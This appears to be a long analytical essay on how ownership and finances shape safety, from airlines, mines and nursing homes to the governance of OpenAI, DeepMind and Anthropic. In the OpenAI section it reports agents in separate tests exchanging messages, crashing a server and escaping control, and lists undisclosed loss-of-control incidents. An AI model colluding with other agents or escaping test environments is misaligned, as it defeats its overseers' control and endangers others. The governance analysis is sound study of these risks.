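Few airlines change their form of ownership in a way that allows such a comparison, but their profits vary constantly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, collected the records of 35 American carriers from 1957 to 1986. The study counted events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft as accidents. Airlines averaged about 1.3 a year. Rose estimated how the accident rate per flight depended on an airline's operating margin, the share of its sales left after operating costs. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

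A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a common measure of spread) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. The data are compatible with anything from a 14% fall to no effect. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This counts against the idea that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety. It does not rule out a shared cause that changes over time, such as a badly planned expansion that hurts profits one year and safety the next.

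The link between margins and accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines. When Rose compared each one with its own record, the same rise in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents. The six largest carriers showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the federal regulator may watch them more closely.

Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that end without serious harm. There were 87 incidents per million flights, compared with about three accidents, so incidents should have given more reliable statistics. But the data relied on airlines to report many of them, and failures to report are hard to detect. International flights appeared to have only 1% to 5% as many incidents as comparable domestic flights, even though the accident records showed them to be more dangerous. Rose attributed this at least partly to missing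 reports. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which might mean that the more profitable airlines were less safe or that they reported incidents more honestly.

According to a Brigham Young University summary, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One explanation is that a small saving on safety can help an airline reach a target it would otherwise just miss, but is little use to one far below its target. If so, the poorest airlines aren't necessarily the most likely to have accidents.

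### Debt, booms and injuries at work

Workers get injured at almost every kind of company, so studies of injuries have much more data. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used the federal government's annual survey of injuries and illnesses, according to Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication. They found that injury rates rise with a company's debts, rise when it loses cash, and fall when it gains cash.

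The finding about debt is weak evidence on its own, because a badly run company may both borrow heavily and neglect its machinery. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied gains and losses of cash that plausibly had nothing to do with how a company managed safety. In a 2013 draft, they compared each workplace with its own past and found that these changes in cash had more effect on safety at companies with more debt. The argument depends on the changes being unrelated to how companies managed safety. They also found that injuries substantially reduce a company's value, so companies short of cash appear to skimp on safety even though doing so costs their owners money later.

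Lenders can add to the pressure. A loan contract usually contains covenants, promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and a company that breaks one gives the lender power to demand changes. Earlier research had mostly found that lenders' supervision was good for companies, but *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke covenants, and attributes this to lenders' demands for lower costs. A company that breaks a covenant is usually already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the lender's influence from the effects of that trouble.

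More money doesn't always make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices they can't control. A higher price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety but also makes stopping work more expensive. If an hour's repair costs a mine $10,000 of lost metal at normal prices, it costs $20,000 when the price doubles. The study found that higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. When a mine received more cash without a stronger reason to produce, injuries fell. Mines may also hire inexperienced workers during a boom, which would explain some of the injuries, though it explains the breaches less obviously.

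Targets set by the stock market may have a similar effect. In 2017 Caskey and Ozel reported more injuries at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Investors can't easily see safety spending, so it is tempting to cut when a company is slightly short of a forecast. The study was observational, and a sudden rush of orders could have raised both profits and injuries. Still, the pattern resembles Madsen's finding about airlines close to their goals.

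If the stock market creates this pressure, companies that leave it should become safer. Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell significantly after such buyouts, and they argue that going private relieved the companies of short-term pressure. The result is surprising because buyouts add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had linked to more injuries. Better management may have prevented more injuries than tighter finances caused, or the funds may have chosen companies where safety was about to improve anyway.

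Some owners have an even longer horizon. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studies companies controlled by foundations, which are common in Denmark and include the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Judging by the injury studies, less debt and less hurry should be good for safety, but Thomsen and colleagues did not measure accidents. Any caution in these companies may also predate foundation ownership, because founders choose which companies to give to a foundation, and a cautious founder may already have built a cautious company.

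### Private equity in nursing homes

The strongest evidence that an owner can increase deaths comes from nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed about 12,400 American for-profit homes from 2000 to 2017, of which private equity funds bought 1,674. It covered 4.2 million patients on short stays, often to recover after hospital treatment, who had Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

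Gupta and colleagues first compared the homes before and after a purchase, the same kind of comparison used for the reactors. The share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, about 2% of the average rate. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care.

To deal with this, the study relied on people's tendency to choose a home nearby. It compared patients by how much closer they lived to a home owned by private equity than to any other home. Living five miles closer raised the chance of going to a private equity home by 2.6 percentage points, but was almost unrelated to how ill a patient was. Any extra deaths among people who lived closer should therefore come from the homes. For example, if living five miles closer raised the death rate by 0.052 points, the effect of going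 to such a home would be 0.052 ÷ 0.026, or 2 points. Gupta and colleagues found roughly this effect, which is an 11% increase in the death rate. They estimate that private equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

After a home was bought, nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks. These staffing changes fit the finding that deaths rose proportionally more among patients who were less ill and depended mainly on everyday care. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled.

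The 11% applies most directly to patients who went to a private equity home because it was near, and who may have been less able to shop around. Some patients did slightly better in these homes. The method accounts more fully for how patients choose homes than for how funds choose them, although Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before a purchase. Huang and Bowblis, by contrast, found little evidence that care got worse for long-stay residents in Ohio, but they didn't study deaths. Two other studies found that private equity homes did at least as well as others during the COVID-19 pandemic.

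### What separates the cases

Private equity ownership was associated with fewer injuries in one study and more deaths in another, so profit-seeking ownership can't simply be called dangerous or safe. The table lists some differences between the industries that might explain the conflicting results.

| Industry | Change studied | What happened to harm | What harm costs the owner | Who can detect it |
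|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Sale to an independent company | No worse, perhaps better | Sales lost during a shutdown | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Airlines | Higher profit | Fell, mainly at smaller airlines | Custom, insurance and wages | Regulator, passengers and insurers |
| Workplaces in general | More debt or less cash | Rose | A lower company value | Workers and a federal survey |
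| Metal mines | Higher metal prices | Rose | Less than a lost hour of production, perhaps | Workers and safety inspectors |
| Nursing homes | Private equity purchase | Deaths rose for many patients | Little, when the government pays | Government ratings that few patients use |

The clearest difference between these industries is how much a failure costs the owner. An unsafe reactor stops earning money, while a nursing home gets on average 75% of its revenue from the government and can go on filling its beds after patients die. Gupta and colleagues found support for this explanation among nursing homes, where quality fell mainly in those that got an above-average share of their income from Medicare. But cost to the owner can't be the whole explanation, because injuries also reduce a company's value, and companies short of cash still let them rise. Safety therefore also depends on whether the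 owner can afford precautions before an accident happens.

Measurement alone does not seem to be enough. The American government inspects nursing homes and publishes ratings of up to five stars, but earlier research found that patients respond to them weakly or not at all. The nuclear regulator's measurements matter more because it can shut a plant it considers unsafe. Hausman warns that the good results might disappear under a weaker regulator.

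Customers who can judge quality may help make an industry safer, but the nuclear case shows that an industry can stay safe without them. Electricity is the same whichever reactor produces it, so buyers have no reason to ask how safe the plant is. Customer choice matters more in nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that private equity improved the availability of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced little.

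These explanations are plausible, but the five industries differ in many other ways, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. The comparisons within a single industry therefore deserve more weight than the comparison between reactors and nursing homes.

### When the results carry over to AI developers

The mechanism might carry over to AI if the conditions that made it work are present, but none of the percentages can be applied. For example, a rise in an airline's profit margin can't be used to predict how much longer a developer will test a model.

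The nuclear mechanism works only if somebody can stop the business after a safety failure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day, so suspending all its products for 30 days would cost it $5.5 billion in sales. A developer that seriously expected such a suspension would have a strong commercial reason to prevent the failures that trigger it. The incentive would be much weaker if customers could keep using the model while the developer investigated, as patients kept entering nursing homes. It would also apply only to failures that the authorities could detect.

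Business customers notice a chatbot's everyday errors, as in Tsoy's model, but they are less likely to notice misuse that harms strangers, which is closer to the nursing-home case. Published safety grades, such as the Future of Life Institute's, might not help much if customers give them as little attention as patients give nursing homes' star ratings.

The mining study may be the most useful guide to a developer with plenty of money. Developers can use computing capacity either for safety, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, or for paying customers. When demand is high, monitoring means giving up more revenue, just as an hour's repair does at a mine. A share sale brings in cash without raising demand. If developers behave like mines, safety work should suffer when demand surges and benefit when investors provide money. A researcher who only asked whether richer developers were safer would mix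 these two effects together. Anthropic now has to publish regular results, and the findings on profit targets suggest that its safety work would be most at risk in quarters when it is about to narrowly miss investors' expectations.

All these predictions concern harms or precautions that happen often enough for researchers to count them. Catastrophes are too rare for that, even in the nuclear industry. Suppose a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, and a careless new owner doubled it. The 48 sold reactors would still have a 91% chance of getting through ten years without such an accident, compared with 95% under a careful owner. A decade without a disaster would therefore be little evidence of which kind of owner they had. Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of a large one.

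That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, where the same pumps, valves and operators are involved in both. It is less reasonable for AI. Training a model to give fewer wrong answers about airline tickets may do nothing to stop it from helping with a biological weapon, and a more capable model could answer the ticket questions better while giving more dangerous help with the weapon. Researchers would need to study small failures of the same kind as the large one, such as a model getting out of a test environment and doing little damage.

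To compare the safety of AI developers, researchers would also need reliable incident counts. American reactors must report their status to the regulator every day, and aircraft crashes are hard to hide, but AI developers know about many of their failures before anyone else does. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules better without changing how carefully they ran the plants. Reported incidents can therefore rise while safety stays the same, and a developer that reports more incidents than its rivals may only be more candid.

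American law limits what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the insurance that plants had to maintain at about $660 million. Ignoring inflation, a typical two-reactor plant would lose that much in sales if it were shut down for about 230 days. The prospect of a long shutdown can therefore deter the owner more than the prospect of being sued, but neither loss comes near the cost of a disaster that makes a region uninhabitable. So Hausman thinks that the owner's incentive is inadequate for catastrophes and that strict safety rules are always necessary. Hausman also expects the incentive to weaken at a plant that is about to close, because its owner, like an AI developer close to failure, has few future profits to protect.

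## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit control met commercial pressure?

OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of a laboratory that had nothing to sell, whereas Denmark's foundations own established businesses. They set it up in 2015 to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, and to ensure that it benefited everyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, they first thought a nonprofit could do this best because it would be free of profit incentives. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But donations did not cover the cost of the research (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, 2024), so OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money.

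### A limit on investors' profits

OpenAI formed its for-profit company in Delaware in September 2018, according to its court filing against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), and announced it in March 2019. Investors could buy into the company, but the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, kept the final say.

The company also capped what investors could earn. OpenAI set the limit for the first round at 100 times the money invested and said it expected lower limits in later rounds. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if a $10 million investment would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

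In principle, a cap can make investors more cautious. Suppose an investor who can keep at most $1 billion under the cap must choose between a careful plan that is sure to return $800 million and a reckless one with a 30% chance of returning $4 billion and a 70% chance of returning nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.2 billion on average and looks better. With the cap, it is worth only $300 million on average. But the cap has this effect only if the investment comes close to its limit, and an investor whose money had only doubled could ignore a cap set at 100 times the original investment. The Future of Life Institute complains that the size of the cap was not transparent, so outsiders could not tell how many investors were near it.

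By 2023 the company depended on Microsoft's money and computing power, and on several hundred employees, many of whom had a financial stake in its growth. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could appoint a director.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, reconstruct the next five days. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made their job harder, but they gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. According to Brockman, the only other manager who had known in advance was Mira Murati, whom the board made interim chief executive.

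By the next day, investors and staff were pushing for Altman's return, and press reports suggested that the board was open to it. On 19 November the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under a new board whose only member from the old one was Adam D'Angelo.

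One explanation is that legal control gave the board little power once staff and investors could leave. Nobody had to overturn the dismissal in court, because if all the signatories had left, the directors would have had only about 30 people to direct. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress Microsoft's offer, which gave the staff a place to move together. If they are right, a large majority of irreplaceable staff could reverse almost any dismissal they disliked, however well the board had prepared it. The timing mostly fits this explanation, although the pressure on the board began before Microsoft announced its offer.

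The staff also had money at stake. In November 2023 they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the staff had supported Altman for the sake of the mission. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts that former employees disputed this and pointed to financial incentives and distrust inside the company. The staff letter can't settle the disagreement, since people with either motive would have signed it.

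Others blame the way the board handled the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the episode for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side. In their letter, the staff attacked the directors' competence.

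On this account, a board could dismiss a chief executive and keep the company together if it showed people its reasons. OpenAI's directors had material that they did not publish at the time. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who voted for the dismissal, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But clumsy handling can't be the whole explanation, because employees of most companies can't force out a board that has treated their chief executive unfairly. The handling may explain why OpenAI's staff were angry, but the offer from Microsoft may explain why their anger mattered so much.

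According to Stokel-Walker, WilmerHale also found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. If so, the documents should contain complaints about honesty and management but no argument over a particular model, and the episode would be poor evidence about whether a nonprofit can stop a dangerous release. The board's statement fits this reading, but the staff letter fits it less well. Its signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, so someone had presumably been making it.

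Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board's loss of trust was also a safety issue. Part-time directors learn about safety tests largely from the chief executive, so they can't oversee safety once they stop believing what they are told, even when no model is in dispute. WilmerHale may be right about what set off the decision without having shown that safety was irrelevant. OpenAI has not published the full report, and the board that commissioned it owed its position to Altman's return.

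A dispute over a dangerous model might also have ended differently, because engineers who had seen alarming test results might have supported the directors instead of threatening to leave. The board had given the staff no reason to fear anything, so their victory over it is weaker evidence that they would defeat a board to release a model they feared.

### The safety staff who left in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing capacity the company had secured at the time, but dissolved the team ten months later. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing capacity.

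These resignations had far less effect than the staff letter. The threat to leave worked like a control right in November because nearly all the staff made it at once and a rich company was ready to hire them all. A few safety researchers could leave without stopping the business, and their departure removed some of the people most likely to object to the next release.

In McDonnell and Rozenshtein's view, Altman gained power during this period and many insiders felt that OpenAI was neglecting its safety promises. The timing fits the view that the failed dismissal weakened the people who wanted caution. But ChatGPT had already made OpenAI a consumer business a year before the dismissal, which might have pushed safety work aside under any board. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise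 the company. The silence of others who left is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and spent the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders themselves cited commercial pressure, saying they needed the change to attract more investment.

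State attorneys general enforce the laws that protect property given to charity. In January 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In April a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) from a group of nonprofits and labour leaders accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. The Not For Private Gain campaign also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May the nonprofit's chairman announced that it would keep control of the company after all. The company still wanted to become a public benefit corporation, and its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused opponents of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

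The officials succeeded where the old board had failed, partly because OpenAI could not escape their authority as easily as its staff could have escaped the board's by leaving. Four months after the recapitalisation of October 2025, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment with the nonprofit still in charge, which casts doubt on the claim that investors would not fund a company under nonprofit control.

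Investors got rid of the cap, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims had totalled $500 billion. If the company paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement but gets $104 billion with its 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.5 trillion under the cap but gets $2.6 trillion now, or somewhat more if its warrant pays off. The Foundation therefore gains if the company is moderately successful, but loses most of what it would have received from extreme success, the outcome the cap was meant for.

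Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result contrary to the charity's purpose but much better than the original plan. The campaign attributes the improvement to conditions that the two attorneys general secured before agreeing not to object.

### Who can stop a release now

*Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, sets out California's conditions. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through special Class N shares, and this power doesn't depend on the size of its stake, which is 26% of the company's value. While it holds those shares, the company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell most of the business or create other shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore can't take control by buying more stock, but the Foundation's own board could give up control.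 The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which gives the state time to go to court but no automatic veto.

On safety and security, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires, but it leaves open what counts as a safety decision. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring needs extra computing. The directors must ignore the cost to stockholders if they treat this as a safety question, but may weigh it if they treat this as a budget question. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes safety decisions from others.

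The chief executive still ordinarily makes release decisions, subject to the company's board, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release. Under California's memorandum, a contract between the company and the Foundation is also to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions.

If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead unless members notice a problem in time, whereas if the company needs their approval, it must wait until they give it. Challenger's managers had a similar choice between assuming that a launch was safe and requiring proof. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which rule applies, and its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

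The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that it had caused other delays by requesting more data, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that the nonprofit's control has affected releases. It weakens a claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed or what it was worried about. Some of the delays may have come before the agreement, since the committee already existed. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge whether the extra time made a model safer.

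Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. It also reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that ensures safety. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but these claims can be checked. OpenAI could answer the first by publishing the committee's staff and budget.

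The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another weakness. Agents from supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages by May 2026. On 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's power to halt a release was little help because OpenAI had not released the model. Its broader authority covers development, but the committee could have used it only if it knew about the warnings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee, which OpenAI has since assigned to oversee the investigation.

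### Directors who sit on both boards

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but this power is hard to use because most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves. When OpenAI recapitalised, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, also sit on both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The agreement requires anyone who serves on both boards to attend annual training on their duties. This might help an honest director who is unsure which interest comes first, but it does little about the underlying conflict.

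Both states therefore wanted at least one person besides Kolter to serve only the Foundation, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware's condition, set out in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano is the second. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which probably means someone who is a director when the year ends, as Not For Private Gain paraphrases it. If it instead means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify.

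Christiano brings technical knowledge to a committee that otherwise depends heavily on the company's explanations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and says the appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. A director with these views seems more likely to use the committee's powers than one who regards the Foundation as a grant-maker. Two directors still can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, which could change the committee's authority after giving California notice.

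### What the courts have and have not decided

Musk, whose own AI company competed with OpenAI, sued in 2024. Ruwitch (2026) reports that the suit sought to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jury therefore never considered whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises. The verdict is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose. The sworn testimony from the trial, including Kolter's and Taylor's, is more useful for research on the company.

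California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not list breach of the 2025 agreement among its legal grounds or mention the agreement in its introduction. The state might have had a case under the agreement, because OpenAI had promised the attorney general regular meetings and timely information about its operations, and the state now accuses it of refusing to give details of incidents. The state may have chosen the other laws because they offer more remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California is asking for court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged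 violations, while the agreement only specifies which court will settle disputes.

The state alleges that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If it can prove this, the case would be strong evidence that nonprofit control had not protected the company from commercial pressure. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If developers with ordinary owners have had similar escapes, the cause may be the technology or competition between developers, and OpenAI's structure may have made little difference.

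The complaint attributes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano used the same words when he joined the Foundation's board, so the state appears to be citing one of the Foundation's own directors against it. OpenAI also told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The evidence in court may show how many of the incidents the safety committee knew about, and when.

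### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had then spent years negotiating for more independence. One idea was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofits use, on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff so in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind.

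At both OpenAI and DeepMind, people who wanted a public purpose to outrank commercial interests lost to those who supplied the money, so the pressure is not unique to OpenAI. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but couldn't make the decision last once the staff rebelled. DeepMind's founders never had legal control and were asking Google, the owner, to give it up, which Google could simply refuse to do.

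DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did, but they would have needed someone else to pay for their work. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google covered its costs. OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft, which wanted to keep the business going under the same leaders. The ability to leave therefore helps whichever side has a rich backer, and in 2023 Microsoft backed Altman. If an equally rich company had offered to fund a more cautious OpenAI under the old board, some of the staff might have stayed.

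It is also unclear whether independence would have made DeepMind safer. An independent DeepMind would have had to replace Google's money, perhaps by selling products sooner or by finding investors less patient than Google, which could wait years for a return.

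## Can a trust and special shares hold a listed developer to its mission?

DeepMind's founders had already sold their company to Google, so they had to ask Google for independence. Anthropic's founders settled who would control their company before they offered shares to the public. Public shareholders can't choose Anthropic's directors, and they can't outvote the founders as long as the founders agree with one another.

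As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could already give up profit for its mission without breaking the law. Anthropic did not think this was enough, because its directors were allowed to consider the public, but the public could not vote them out if they favoured profit. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose directors with the mission in mind. The trust's power grew in stages and, according to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026.

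### Two separate elections

Anthropic's trust owns a single Class T share, which elects four directors and can generally remove them. The founders own a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote for the other three. Because neither votes in the other's election, Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding their powers together as if they were shares of one vote. Together, the trust and the founders choose the whole board. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

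The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together they own about a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this holding. Together they would then own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. A founder may also keep the votes on shares given to a charity, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

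The founders hold the Class F share through a jointly owned company and need a majority among themselves to vote it. If they can't reach one, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so the outcome would depend on the investors whose influence the share was designed to limit. For example, if a shareholder proposal splits the founders three against three, with one undecided, and 70% of the public's votes support it, then 70% of the Class F votes also go in favour and the proposal passes.

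The Class F share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, and public shareholders would then elect three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the directors in any year. The trust would still elect a majority, so the staggered terms matter most if the trust's share has also gone. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but those provisions leave them a great deal of room to favour profit.

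### The people who choose the directors

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic sold its shares. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and earlier helped to manage GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do. Richard Fontaine heads a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the American government on national security, joined in October.

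Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. The short term is a weakness if a trustee has to take unpopular positions, because a trustee who annoyed the others could lose their seat within a year.

The trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on the committee. The founders therefore hear about appointments in advance, although the notice requirement does not let them block one. They also helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who found no mandate for the board to decide on releases, told Stokel-Walker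 that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the current four became known for work in AI. Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main task is to pick directors, which people who have run large institutions may do well. But under its policies, Anthropic sometimes also asks them to judge whether a model is safe enough, which takes a different skill. Stubbs has long experience of weighing technical evidence, but even he would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the tests, much as OpenAI's former directors depended on Sam Altman.

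### Changing the trust and enforcing its terms

For three years outsiders could only guess at the trust's rules. A *Wall Street Journal* report, which Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained on 22 October that a body able to block important decisions was operating under undisclosed terms. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so the public offering made the trust much easier to study.

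Earlier that month, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) had searched the company's charter for a way to overrule the trust. Under the charter, the trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. The writer presumed that the trust agreement itself let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz read the prospectus after Anthropic filed it and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

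Employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, and needing their support restrains the founders if many of them would refuse it. If 5,000 employees had equal votes and a simple majority could overrule the trust, the founders would need 2,501 of them. If overruling it took 85%, any 751 employees could protect the trust by voting against the founders. Commentators have paid far more attention to the founders' 50.1% than to this threshold, although the threshold matters more in a serious dispute.

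The revolt at OpenAI suggests that employees are more likely to side with their leaders than restrain them. But Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, so they would not have to threaten to resign to influence the outcome.

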